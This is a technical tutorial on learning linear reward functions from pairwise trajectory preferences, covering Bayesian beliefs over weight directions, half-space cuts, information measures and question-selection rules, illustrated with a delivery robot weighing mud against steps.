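# Representing beliefs about reward functions learned from pairwise trajectory preferences

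## Linear rewards, trajectory comparisons and beliefs

Preference-based reward learning infers what a person wants a machine to do by showing them pairs of example behaviours and asking which is better. A program uses the choices to estimate a reward function, which gives every possible behaviour a score, and a planner can then search for the behaviour with the highest score. The approach suits tasks that people can judge but cannot easily perform or score. For example, most people can tell which of two robot-arm motions they prefer, but few can steer an arm with seven joints, and hardly anyone could give a motion a numerical score.

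The formulation below goes back to *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, in which Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) worked on simulated driving. They kept a probability distribution over a continuous space of reward functions and chose each question so that the answer would remove as much of that space as possible. Researchers still use much the same set-up. For example, *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a delivery robot that trades path length against the type of ground it crosses. A simpler delivery robot, whose reward depends only on mud and distance, is enough to illustrate the formulation.

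### Trajectories, features and linear reward

A trajectory ξ is a finite sequence of states and actions, such as the delivery robot's positions and moves until the parcel arrives. Whole trajectories are hard to compare directly, so a function f maps each one to a feature vector f(ξ) of d numbers. For the delivery robot, d = 2, and the features are the number of mud patches crossed and the number of steps taken, in that order. Tung and colleagues compute the feature vector by summing the features of each step, discounting later steps. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) allows any function of the whole trajectory, such as a car's smallest distance to the nearest other car, which cannot be computed by summing over steps.

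The reward is a weighted sum of the features:

r(ξ) = w·f(ξ) = w₁f₁(ξ) + … + w_d f_d(ξ)

The vector w holds the reward weights, and w* stands for the true ones, those of the respondent (the person or program that answers the questions). Suppose the respondent dislikes both mud and steps, and minds one mud patch as much as three extra steps. Then w* = (−3, −1) will do. A shortcut across a field with 3 mud patches and 10 steps scores −9 − 10 = −19. The road, with no mud and 16 steps, scores −16, so the respondent picks the road. In general the respondent prefers ξ_A to ξ_B when

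w*·(f(ξ_A) − f(ξ_B)) > 0.

Only the difference between the feature vectors enters, and anything the two trajectories share cancels out.

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, repeat Ng and Russell's argument from 2000 that linear rewards keep the computation feasible and that anything nonlinear can go into the features. The linear assumption is therefore mostly an assumption about the list of features. Bıyık had users teach a robot a variant of mini-golf with eight targets, and under a linear reward the best shot always lay near a corner of the area the robot could reach, whichever target the user liked. After 15 questions per user, a more flexible model predicted users' answers significantly better. Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, avoid the same problem in a table-setting task by adding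 a third feature to each object's two coordinates, the negative of its squared distance from the plate. A weighted sum of the three can peak at any spot on the table, and the reward is still linear in w.

### Scale invariance

Multiplying w* by ten changes the two routes' scores to −190 and −160, so the road is still preferred. For any positive number c, the product (cw)·(f(ξ_A) − f(ξ_B)) has the same sign as w·(f(ξ_A) − f(ξ_B)), so w and cw agree on every comparison. No number of error-free answers can therefore distinguish (−3, −1) from (−30, −10). A negative c reverses every preference, so w and −w disagree on every comparison that isn't a tie.

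Only the direction of w remains to be learned, and a direction in d dimensions has d − 1 degrees of freedom. The delivery robot example has two features, so the direction is a single angle. Once we know that the respondent dislikes both features, that angle is equivalent to an exchange rate between them, here three steps per mud patch.

The direction of the weight vector depends on the features' units. If the robot's designer counts distance in blocks of ten steps, the same respondent has weights (−3, −10), and the vector points mostly along the distance axis instead of the mud axis. An angle between two weight vectors means little unless the features are on comparable scales.

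### Ways to fix the scale

Since length carries no information here, most authors restrict w to a bounded set. The cleanest choice is the unit sphere, all w with ‖w‖ = 1, which contains each direction exactly once. The weights of the respondent above become (−0.949, −0.316). The sphere allows any combination of signs and leaves out only the zero vector, which would represent a respondent who cares about nothing on the list. Mirenzi and Admoni use the sphere, as do Shi and Knox in their theory.

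Tung and colleagues restrict w to the unit ball, ‖w‖ ≤ 1, as do Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) in *Asking Smarter Questions*. Tung and colleagues say this makes w unique, but it doesn't if answers are error-free, since w and w/2 both lie in the ball and give the same answer to every comparison. This redundancy is harmless because it only adds a coordinate, the length of w, that doesn't affect the answers. Length does matter in Tung and colleagues' noisy answer model, where a larger gap in reward makes the respondent more likely to choose the better option. Under that model, the respondent whose w has unit length picks the road over the shortcut about 72 per cent of the time, and halving w lowers this to about 62 per cent.

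People can read weights that sum to one as shares of importance, but this normalization also requires every weight to be non-negative, so the designer has to define each feature so that more of it is better. For the delivery robot, the features become mud avoided and steps saved, with weights (0.75, 0.25). Without the sign condition, the sum would not bound the weights, since 101 and −100 also add up to one. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) drops the sign condition and bounds the sum of the weights' absolute values instead. Its method needs some bound on the weights. The version for error-free answers ranks possible questions by how widely the reward difference between two trajectories can vary across all weights that fit the answers so far. If w could grow without limit, that range would be infinite for every pair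 whose order those answers don't yet determine.

The last common choice is a box. Shi and Knox's theory uses the sphere, but their algorithm starts from the box in which every weight lies between 0 and 1, and normalises the result afterwards. They note that this assumes non-negative weights, and that the box should run from −1 to 1 if negative weights are needed.

With ten features, the directions with ten known signs make up 1/1024 of the sphere, so a correct sign assumption narrows the belief as much as ten answers that each halve it. If the assumption is wrong, w* lies outside the set, and no sequence of answers can bring it back in. This happens, for example, when mud is assumed to be bad but the respondent is testing tyres and wants the robot in the mud.

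### Bayes' rule and the uniform prior

A belief is a probability distribution p(w) over reward weights. When an answer y arrives, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one:

p(w | y) = P(y | w) p(w) / P(y)

Here P(y | w) is the probability that a respondent with weights w would give that answer, and P(y) is the constant that makes the new belief add up to one. Bıyık assumes that each answer in a series depends only on its own question and on w. The answers' probabilities given w can then be multiplied, and the belief after one answer is the starting point for the next.

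Suppose for simplicity that a mud patch can only be as bad as half a step, one step, three steps or five steps, and that each of these four candidates has a probability of 25 per cent. The respondent prefers the road, which avoids three patches but takes six more steps. This preference fits only if a patch is worse than two steps, so the first two candidates drop to zero and the other two rise to 50 per cent each.

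The calculation needs a prior, the belief before any answer, which is usually uniform. Tung and colleagues choose a uniform prior for generality, though they note that knowledge of the task could give a better one. Mirenzi and Admoni use a uniform prior on the sphere for their analysis. Bıyık instead bases the prior on demonstrations, in which a person has already steered the robot through the task a few times.

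A uniform distribution means something different on each set, even though it sounds neutral. For a respondent who dislikes both mud and steps, the table shows the probability that one mud patch is worse than three steps under a uniform distribution over each set.

| Set | Condition on w | Signs allowed | Chance that a patch is worse than three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit sphere | ‖w‖ = 1 | any | 20% |
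| Unit ball | ‖w‖ ≤ 1 | any | 20% |
| Weights that sum to one | each w_i ≥ 0, total 1 | non-negative | 25% |
| Box | each w_i from 0 to 1, or from −1 to 1 | non-negative, or any | 17% |

A uniform prior on the box favours rewards in which all features count about equally, because the corners hold extra volume. A uniform prior on weights that sum to one instead favours rewards that a single feature dominates. With two features, a uniform prior on the box from −1 to 1 gives a diagonal direction twice the probability density of a direction along one axis. With ten features, the ratio is 100,000. A uniform prior on the ball gives the same distribution over directions as a uniform prior on the sphere, because the ball reaches equally far in every direction.

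To draw a vector uniformly from the sphere, we can draw d independent numbers from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1) and divide the resulting vector z by its length. For example, z = (−1.2, 0.5) has length 1.3 and yields w = (−0.923, 0.385), which represents a respondent who dislikes mud and somewhat likes long walks. The method works because the joint density of the d numbers is proportional to exp(−‖z‖²/2), which depends only on the length of z, so all directions are equally likely. Uniform draws from a box would produce too many vectors pointing toward its corners, and dividing by the length would not correct this. If the weights must be non-negative, we can take their absolute values at the end.

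### Noiseless answers

An answer is noiseless if the respondent always picks the trajectory with the higher true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write the probability of choosing ξ_A as 1 when w·f(ξ_A) > w·f(ξ_B) and 0 when the inequality is reversed. This assumes that the features cover everything the respondent cares about, that the weights stay the same across questions, and that the respondent never makes a mistake, even when the two rewards are nearly equal. People don't meet these assumptions, and most work with human respondents uses a model in which they often choose wrongly when the rewards are close.

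Theorists assume noiseless answers anyway because they simplify Bayes' rule. Every P(y | w) is 0 or 1, so an answer eliminates the weights that contradict it and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. If the prior is uniform, the belief stays uniform over the remaining weights, and questions about learning become questions about the size and shape of a region. Mirenzi and Admoni prove their results in this setting and note that the results no longer hold exactly for their own simulated learner, which only lowers the probability of contradicting weights. The assumption also suits simulations, since a program that computes w*·f(ξ) and reports the larger value is noiseless by construction. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conjecture that noiseless answers can model language models that label comparisons, because the standard noise model was meant for people. They use the noisy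 model for their simulated human respondents.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of trajectories, whereas a standard form of noise also reveals how far apart they are, because the frequency of mistakes depends on the size of the gap. The missing information can matter when outcomes are uncertain. In one counterexample from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), a risky action leads with equal chance to a win or to a loss worth −10. Suppose the alternative is a safe option worth 0. A noiseless respondent ranks win, safe option and loss in the same order whether the win is worth 5 or 15, but the gamble averages −2.5 in the first case and +2.5 in the second, so it is better than the safe option only in the second. Comparisons can determine a trade-off only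 if there are trajectories that test it. If the field and the road were the only routes in town, the delivery robot's designer could learn only that a mud patch is worse than two steps.

### Why keep a belief and not a best guess

A best guess of three steps per patch predicts every answer with certainty, so it gives no help in choosing the next question. A belief does help, because its candidate reward functions predict different answers to some comparisons and the same answer to others. Merker and colleagues describe a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee past a laptop and a person. In the demonstrations, the user was careful about the laptop but paid little attention to the distance from the person. A belief corrected for this is narrow on the laptop weight and flat on the weight for distance from the person, which leads to a question about two trajectories that differ in that distance.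 An uncorrected belief fitted to the same demonstrations is too confident about the second weight, and the first questions are used to correct it. In simulation, the corrected belief outperformed this standard starting point by up to 30.8 per cent when few questions were asked.

A belief also helps decide when to stop asking questions. The guess (−3, −1) alone doesn't show whether it came from two answers or fifty. Bıyık compares the information expected from the next question with a penalty for asking it, and stops when the information no longer outweighs the penalty. In 100 simulated runs, the stopping points matched the point where the running total of information minus penalties was highest.

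Keeping a belief also helps the robot avoid acting on a trade-off that is still uncertain. Suppose the answers so far are consistent with every rate between two and five steps per patch. If a shortcut crosses one patch and saves six steps, it is better under all the remaining candidates, so the robot can take it even though the belief is still wide. If the shortcut saves only four steps, it is better under some candidates and worse under others. A robot using only a best guess of three would go through the mud with no sign of this disagreement, whereas a robot using the full belief could detect it and either ask or take the road. An average over the belief doesn't show the uncertainty either. Mirenzi and Admoni point out that a single well-aimed answer can make the average direction exactly equal to w* while the uncertainty is still large.

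Shi and Knox keep only the region of weights that fit the answers, without assigning probabilities within it. They use a centre of that region to choose each new question, and they consider it an advantage that their method outputs definite weights. The region is enough to check whether all candidates agree on a route, but not to measure how lopsided a disagreement is. Probabilities require more computation, and Bıyık concedes that Bayesian learning becomes infeasible as the number of parameters grows. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) likewise describes earlier work that chose questions by expected information as limited to small models, such as linear ones. A full belief is practical to compute with a handful of features and one weight for each.

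## How comparisons cut the space of reward weights

Each error-free answer rules out all the weights on one side of a flat boundary. The remaining weights form a region that we can draw when there are two features and describe with a list of inequalities when there are more.

### One answer keeps a half-space

The respondent prefers ξ_A to ξ_B when w*·(f(ξ_A) − f(ξ_B)) > 0. The designer knows the two feature vectors and the answer but not w*, so the same inequality can serve as a test for candidate weights. Only its sign matters, so we can scale the feature difference to length one. If ξ_A is the preferred trajectory, this gives the constraint direction

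a = (f(ξ_A) − f(ξ_B)) / ‖f(ξ_A) − f(ξ_B)‖

and a candidate w survives if a·w ≥ 0.

The remaining weight vectors form a half-space, the region on one side of a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). The hyperplane is perpendicular to a, and it passes through the origin because the inequality has no constant term, so it cuts the unit sphere in half. The first answer therefore always removes exactly half of a uniform prior on the sphere, whichever two trajectories the designer chose, as long as their features differ.

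For the delivery robot, we can adapt an example from Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, where a robot with the same trade-off of three steps per mud patch teaches its reward to a person by demonstrating routes. Suppose the direct route crosses one mud patch and a detour avoids it at the cost of two extra steps. The respondent loses 3 on the direct route and 2 on the detour, and so picks the detour. The feature difference, preferred minus rejected, is (−1, 2), and the constraint is

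−w_mud + 2w_step ≥ 0.

If steps are bad, this says that a mud patch is at least as bad as two steps.

Lee and colleagues get the same inequality from a demonstration, because a viewer can compare the demonstrated route with another that the robot could have taken. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) treats each such constraint as one piece of knowledge about the reward. In its example of a robot vacuum cleaner, a constraint might concern the trade-off between path length and distance from furniture.

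### Several answers leave a cone

The next question sets one mud patch against a detour of four extra steps. The respondent now loses 3 in the mud and 4 on the detour, and goes through the mud. The feature difference is (1, −4), so

w_mud − 4w_step ≥ 0.

Only weights that satisfy both inequalities survive. After K answers with constraint directions a₁, …, a_K, the surviving set is

C = {w : a_i·w ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, K}.

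This set is a cone, since multiplying w by a positive number doesn't change the sign of any a_i·w. It is also convex. If w and w′ are in the set and α and β are not negative, then a_i·(αw + βw′) = α(a_i·w) + β(a_i·w′) ≥ 0, so αw + βw′ is in the set too. If the answers are error-free, the cone is never empty, because w* satisfies every inequality. Bıyık forms the feasible set by the same intersection for reward functions in general, but without linearity the set can have curved sides and need not be convex.

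The feasible region R is the part of the cone that lies on the unit sphere. With two features, R is an arc of a circle. With three, it is a patch of the sphere bounded by arcs of great circles, which are the circles that cut a sphere in half.

Together, the two delivery answers require 4w_step ≤ w_mud ≤ 2w_step. Both weights must then be negative, since the sphere excludes the case where both are zero. Someone who walks two extra steps to avoid a patch, but won't walk four, must dislike both mud and steps. The answers therefore determine the signs without any prior assumption about them, and they show that one patch is as bad as two to four steps. On the circle, R is the arc between the directions of (−2, −1) and (−4, −1), about 12.5 degrees wide.

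Error-free answers rule out some weights and leave the relative probabilities of the remaining weights unchanged. With a uniform prior, the exact posterior is therefore uniform on R and zero outside it, so the list of constraint directions completely represents the belief.

A belief that is uniform on the arc is not uniform over exchange rates. Rates between two and three steps per patch take up 8.1 of the 12.5 degrees, so they have a probability of 65 per cent. If the designer counts distance in blocks of ten steps and again starts from a uniform prior, the probability of those rates after the same two answers is 51 per cent. The answers determine the ends of the range, but how probability varies inside it depends on the prior and the units.

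### Removed mass and bits

Mirenzi and Admoni measure the effect of an answer by the share of the current belief that it deletes. Let σ(R) be the fraction of the sphere's surface that R covers, so that the whole sphere has σ = 1. The removed mass of a cut along a is

V(a) = σ(R ∩ {w : a·w < 0}) / σ(R),

and the answer delivers b = −log₂(1 − V) bits. An answer that deletes half the belief gives one bit, and one that deletes three quarters gives two.

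The first delivery answer cuts the circle from 360 to 180 degrees, so V = 0.5 and b = 1. The second cuts the remaining 180 degrees to 12.5, so V is about 0.93 and b = log₂(180/12.5), or about 3.8.

| Answer | Feature difference (mud, steps) | Arc left | Removed mass V | Bits b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two extra steps over one patch | (−1, 2) | 180° | 50% | 1.0 |
| One patch over four extra steps | (1, −4) | 12.5° | 93% | 3.8 |
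| Two extra steps over two patches | (−2, 2) | 12.5° | 0% | 0 |

Bits add up across answers. By the definition of removed mass, answer t shrinks the region from σ(R_{t−1}) to σ(R_t) = (1 − V_t)σ(R_{t−1}). The starting region is the whole sphere, so after K answers

σ(R_K) = (1 − V₁)(1 − V₂) … (1 − V_K).

Taking minus log₂ of both sides turns the product into a sum:

log₂(1/σ(R_K)) = b₁ + b₂ + … + b_K.

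In the example, the two answers together give 4.8 bits, which matches log₂(360/12.5). Each V must refer to the belief just before its own answer. Either answer alone would have halved the circle and given one bit, so adding those separate amounts gives an incorrect total of two bits.

The total number of bits depends only on the final region and the prior, but each answer's share depends on the order of the questions. If the designer had asked about the four-step detour first, that answer would have given one bit and the two-step answer 3.8. A designer who assumes that mud and steps are both bad begins with a quarter of the circle, and the same answers, in their original order, give 1.8 and 1.1 bits. This total is two bits lower because the assumption already fixes the signs of both weights.

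The second answer provided so many bits because it had a probability of only 7 per cent under the belief at the time. The opposite answer would have provided 0.1 bits.

When several people take turns teaching one robot, each teacher's model of what the robot knows falls behind when someone else teaches. Mirenzi and Admoni use the addition rule to track this lag. In bits, the lag is log₂ of the ratio of the region in the teacher's model to the robot's actual region. Every answer a teacher misses increases the lag by exactly the number of bits it gave the robot. For example, a second teacher who knows only about the two-step answer is 3.8 bits behind. If she now teaches the four-step answer again, her model catches up but the robot learns nothing. The robot can prevent this by telling her what it already knows. This calculation is exact only for hard cuts, so Mirenzi and Admoni measure the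 lag with a different distance for their simulated robot.

### Redundant answers

An answer is redundant if every surviving weight vector is already consistent with it, so it removes no probability mass and gives zero bits. Suppose the designer asks whether the respondent would take two extra steps to avoid two mud patches. After the two earlier answers, the reply must be yes. The feature difference is (−2, 2) = 3(−1, 2) + (1, −4), so the new inequality is a weighted sum of the old ones. By Farkas' lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities, a constraint is redundant exactly when its direction is a sum of non-negative multiples of the existing directions.

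Someone who walks two extra steps to avoid one patch of mud would not necessarily do the same to avoid two. Weights of (1.5, 1), which belong to someone who enjoys both mud and walking, are consistent with the first choice. This person prefers two extra steps to one patch, since 2 > 1.5, but prefers two patches to two extra steps, since 3 > 2. After the first answer alone, asking about two patches would still remove 10 per cent of the belief. Lee and colleagues assume that people already expect actions to reduce reward, and under this assumption the first answer makes the second question redundant.

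With more features, a linear program can do the checking. This is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, and standard software solves it efficiently. To test a new direction a, we

minimise a·w subject to a_i·w ≥ 0 for every earlier answer i, and −1 ≤ w_j ≤ 1 for every feature j.

The bounds on w_j keep the minimum finite without excluding any direction. The minimum can't exceed zero, since w = 0 satisfies all the constraints. If it equals zero, the answer is redundant. If it is negative, the minimizing w is a surviving candidate that contradicts the answer.

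Before asking a question, the designer doesn't know the answer, and so needs both the minimum and the maximum of the reward difference across the candidates. For two patches against two extra steps, the difference runs from 0 to 1.5 in favour of the detour, so all candidates agree. For two patches against six extra steps, it runs from −1 to 0.5, so the candidates disagree and either answer will rule some out. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues rank questions by the width of this range, but give a pair a score of zero if all candidates agree on it. A wider range doesn't necessarily mean that the answer removes more mass. Four patches against twelve extra steps would score twice as high as two patches against six, although both questions make the same cut.

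Later answers can also make earlier ones redundant. If the respondent prefers eight extra steps to three patches, the lower limit on the exchange rate rises from 2 to 2.67, and the two-step answer no longer constrains it. Once both limits are in place in the delivery example, only two answers matter at any time, because an arc has only two ends. A region in more dimensions can have many more sides, so more answers can matter at once.

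Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aim to teach a policy, a rule for what to do in each state, with as few demonstrations as possible. They list the half-spaces that define the weights under which the policy is optimal, use linear programs to remove the redundant ones, and then repeatedly choose the demonstration that covers the most remaining half-spaces.

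### Ties and "about equal" answers

Two mud patches and six extra steps each lower the respondent's reward by 6. If the respondent may say that the two routes are equal, that answer gives the equation w_mud = 3w_step, and R shrinks from an arc to the single direction of w*. In general, a tie keeps only the weights on the hyperplane, which reduces the region's dimension by one unless earlier ties already imply the new one. But a tie can't distinguish w from −w, so without the two earlier answers, (3, 1) would have fitted as well as (−3, −1).

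A tie restricts the weights to a hyperplane, which covers none of the sphere's surface, so the removed mass is 1 and the number of bits is infinite. Bayes' rule also fails, because it would divide by the probability of the answer, which is zero. One remedy is to keep a thin band around the hyperplane and let its width go to zero. If the belief was uniform on R before the tie, it is then uniform on the part of R that lies on the hyperplane.

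*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) sets ties aside because a respondent drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of being exactly indifferent between two different options. As the example shows, this argument is less convincing for features that are whole-number counts and for people who think in round exchange rates. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues allow ties and enter them in their linear program as equations.

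Ties cause problems for any method that treats a small volume as a sign that little remains to learn. Brown and Niekum describe this problem in Cakmak and Lopes's 2012 algorithm, which picks demonstrations to shrink the volume of the surviving cone. If two actions are equally good and the teacher demonstrates both, the two demonstrations impose opposite constraints, and only weights on a hyperplane satisfy both. The hyperplane has zero volume, so the algorithm stops, even though with k features a (k − 1)-dimensional space of candidates can remain.

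Brown and Niekum compared the two methods on 20 random grid worlds with eight features. The volume method, with ten million random points per estimate, chose 8.5 single-move demonstrations on average, and the learned policy was wrong in 19 per cent of states. Their own method chose 17.2, and the learned policy was wrong in less than 1 per cent. Ties explain only part of the gap. Even without ties in the teacher's policy, the volume method chose too few demonstrations when there were ten or more features, because estimating a volume from random points becomes unreliable in high dimensions.

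When people say "about equal", they usually mean that the difference is too small to matter. Suppose the respondent says this whenever the gap is worth less than half a step, and the designer knows it. If the respondent calls two patches and six steps "about equal", the exchange rate must be between 2.75 and 3.25 steps per patch. Definite answers also become more informative, because they now imply a gap of at least half a step. The first two answers would have narrowed the rate to between 2.5 and 3.5 instead of between 2 and 4. The "equal" answer then halves that range, which adds about one bit.

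Bıyık replaces the choice with a slider that shows how strongly the respondent prefers one trajectory. If the slider is error-free, any position between the two ends gives an equation in the reward weights and one extra unknown, the reward gap at which this person pushes the slider all the way. He proves that, despite the extra unknown, the feasible set from slider answers lies inside the one from plain choices on the same questions.

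### Which cuts trajectories can produce

So far, we have assumed that the designer can ask about any combination of mud and steps. In practice, each constraint direction has to come from two trajectories that the robot can execute. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) restricts the comparisons to trajectories that obey the system's dynamics. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), each question compares two sequences of actions from the same starting state.

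These restrictions limit what the designer can learn. Suppose the delivery robot moves on a square grid, one square per step. Any two routes between the same two squares then differ by an even number of steps, because each step takes the robot to a square of the other colour if the grid is coloured like a chessboard. If the town's routes also never differ by more than one mud patch, the designer can only test whether a patch is worse than an even number of steps. The respondent's answers can then never shrink the arc between 2 and 4. To test a rate of 3, the designer needs two routes that differ by two patches and six steps.

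How much a demonstration narrows the reward weights can depend on where it starts. Brown and Niekum give the example of a six-cell grid with white and grey cells, where the robot's optimal policy avoids the grey cell. A demonstration from one starting cell shows that grey is no better than white but leaves open whether they are equally bad. A single demonstration from the top right corner, where avoiding the grey cell takes a detour, gives every constraint that the whole policy could give.

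The remaining uncertainty doesn't affect the robot's choices as long as it stays in the same town, because all the weights inside the remaining arc rank the town's routes in the same order. Brown and Niekum prove a similar result for policies. Any weights under which the teacher's policy is optimal lead to behaviour just as good as the teacher's, provided that those weights don't give every state the same reward.

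The remaining uncertainty matters when the robot moves to a new town. Rates of 2.5 and 3.5 steps per patch rank the routes in the first town the same way, but only the higher rate makes two patches outweigh six steps. The designer can reduce this risk by asking for comparisons on several maps. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses "domain" for a group of tasks that share a reward function but differ in layout, so constraints from all of them apply to the same w*.

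Behaviour in a single task always fits infinitely many reward functions. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that if two reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible task, they can differ only by a constant added to the reward of every state. Their scale must also match, because each task adds a known reward to the unknown one, which provides a unit of measurement.

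If a feature never differs between the two trajectories in a question, no answer constrains its weight. Lee and colleagues' robot has a third feature, whether it recharges its battery, and its true weights are proportional to (−3, 3.5, −1) for mud, recharging and steps. Suppose no route passes a charging station. The two delivery answers then have feature differences (−1, 0, 2) and (1, 0, −4). The feasible region is a wedge of the sphere, shaped like a strip of orange peel. It runs between two opposite poles where only recharging matters, with a positive weight at one and a negative weight at the other.

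The wedge is 12.5 degrees wide and covers the same fraction of the sphere as the arc did of the circle, so the two answers again give 1 and 3.8 bits. Yet the belief about recharging hasn't changed. On a sphere in three dimensions, a uniform prior makes each weight uniform between −1 and 1, and the recharging weight, whose true value is 0.74, is still uniform on that range inside the wedge. The bit count measures how much of the sphere the answers ruled out, but not which features they were about.

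Comparisons also can't determine the weight on step count if every trajectory lasts exactly 20 steps, because the step count cancels out. If mud and bumps always occur together, the answers can show how bad the combination is but not how bad each one is. In general, comparisons can constrain w only along the directions spanned by the available feature differences.

Theoretical work often avoids this problem by assumption. Ge and colleagues study large populations in which each person answers only a few questions about, for example, pairs of texts, and they assume that for any direction on the sphere there is a pair whose difference points that way. They defend this as a way to find the limits of the approach. Anything that is impossible with unrestricted questions is also impossible with restricted ones, while a positive result still requires engineers to produce the right pairs. In their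 simulations, Mirenzi and Admoni likewise draw constraint directions from the sphere without checking that any pair of trajectories could produce them. They acknowledge that a teacher's advantage over a robot that picks its own questions depends on which directions are available. The learning speeds in those simulations therefore may not carry over to a task with few distinct routes.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoid the restriction by inventing the trajectories. Their method draws each feature's total at random from a plausible range and asks for a preference between two lists of totals, whether or not any real behaviour could produce them. A designer could ask about two patches against six steps even if the town has no such routes. The two lists in a question differ in at most two features, which the researchers expect to make the choice easier. This doesn't limit what error-free answers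 can eventually reveal, because the exchange rates between pairs of features determine the direction of w.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared the method with two others that learned from real trajectories, in tests on pandemic policy, insulin dosing and traffic control. It needed far fewer preferences than one of them and usually matched or beat the other. A program supplied the preferences in that comparison, and they leave open whether people can make sensible judgements about trajectories that could never happen.

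## How fast a belief narrows

The second delivery answer gave 3.8 bits, but it had only a 7% chance of being given. The other possible answer would have given 0.1 bits, so before asking, the designer could expect only 0.07 × 3.8 + 0.93 × 0.1, or about 0.36 bits.

### At most one bit per comparison

Suppose a comparison splits the belief so that one answer keeps a share m and the other keeps 1 − m. If w* is a random draw from the belief, the first answer arrives with probability m and gives −log₂ m bits. The expected number of bits is then the binary entropy of m:

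H(m) = −m log₂ m − (1 − m) log₂(1 − m).

This is zero when m is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of one bit only when the cut is balanced, at m = ½. A comparison chosen without knowledge of w* therefore yields at most one bit on average. The curve is flat near the middle, so a 60/40 cut still yields 0.97 bits, while a 90/10 cut yields 0.47.

Whether a question is balanced depends on the current belief. After the first delivery answer, the remaining half-circle still includes people who enjoy mud or long walks. A balanced question would compare a route with one that has two more patches of mud and one more step, in effect asking whether mud and steps are bad at all. If the designer assumes from the start that both are bad, the four-step question splits the remaining belief 47 to 53, and the expected information from its answer rises from 0.36 bits to almost one bit.

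*Active Preference-Based Learning* and its successors often state the limit more strongly. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) says that a comparison gives at most one bit of information, as does *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), which describes a software library for this kind of learning. This holds for the average over possible answers, but a single surprising answer can give more than one bit.

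The limit on bits also limits accuracy. Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, studied a related model in which a person's taste is a point in d-dimensional space and the person prefers whichever item is nearer to it. They start from a uniform prior on a cube with sides of length one. Whatever rule picks the questions, the mean squared error after i answers is at least

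d · 2^(−2i/d) / (2πe).

Every d further questions divide this lower bound by four, which halves the error measured as a distance. So halving the error takes about two questions with two features and about ten questions with ten features, even if every question is perfectly chosen.

### Volume removal and information gain

Designers mostly use two rules to choose comparisons. One is volume removal, which Sadigh and colleagues introduced for trajectory preferences. It picks the pair whose answer will remove the most belief. Since the designer doesn't know the answer in advance, *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* scores each pair by the answer that would remove less. With noiseless answers, that score is the smaller of m and 1 − m, where m is the share of belief consistent with one of the two answers.

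Information gain picks the pair whose answer will reduce the belief's entropy the most on average. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, rewrite this quantity as a difference between two uncertainties:

gain = H(m) − (average over the belief of H(P(ξ_A | w))).

Here m is the probability of the answer ξ_A, averaged over the belief. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the respondent's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the robot knew w, because the respondent sometimes makes mistakes.

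If the respondent is noiseless, the weights determine every answer, so the second term is zero and the gain is H(m). H(m) and the smaller of m and 1 − m both rise as m approaches ½, so the two rules rank all comparisons in the same order.

Both rules optimize only the next question, because finding the best whole sequence is computationally intractable in general. If the designer can produce any constraint direction, this loses no expected bits, since a balanced cut is always available and no question yields more. If the robot's routes allow only some directions, greedy choices can do worse than the best sequence. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* repeats a guarantee from Sadigh and colleagues for this case. With ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best adaptive strategy, greedy volume removal deletes at least a fraction 1 − ε of the volume that strategy would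 delete. To delete 90 per cent as much volume as the best strategy, the designer may need 2.3 times as many questions.

### Near-identical trajectories under noise

With noisy answers, the two rules can disagree badly. An answer ξ_A now multiplies the belief at each w by P(ξ_A | w), which leaves a total of m before normalisation and so removes 1 − m. The other answer removes m. Weighted by how likely each answer is, the expected removal is

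m(1 − m) + (1 − m)m = 2m(1 − m),

which is largest, at 50 per cent, when m = ½. If the designer shows the same trajectory twice, every respondent chooses at random and m is exactly ½. Bıyık and colleagues prove in this way that a pair of identical trajectories, which can't teach the robot anything, is an optimal question under volume removal. The answer halves the belief at every w, and normalisation then doubles it everywhere, which restores the original belief.

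Suppose the delivery robot has two equally likely candidates, (−2.5, −1) and (−3.5, −1). Suppose also that the respondent picks ξ_A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−D)), where D is the reward of ξ_A minus that of ξ_B. All three questions below have m = ½.

| Question | Expected volume removed | Information gain with noise | Information gain without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same route twice | 50% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
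| One patch or three extra steps | 50% | 0.04 bits | 1 bit |
| Ten patches or thirty extra steps | 50% | 0.94 bits | 1 bit |

The second and third questions make the same cut, so they are equally good for a noiseless respondent. But the reward gap in the second question is only half a step under either candidate, so a noisy respondent's choice is close to a coin flip. The gap in the third question is ten times larger. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) shows more generally that, when features are confined to a unit ball, information gain favours pairs of trajectories that are far apart in feature space but have equal expected rewards. The robot is then unsure which trajectory the respondent will choose, even though the respondent has a clear preference.

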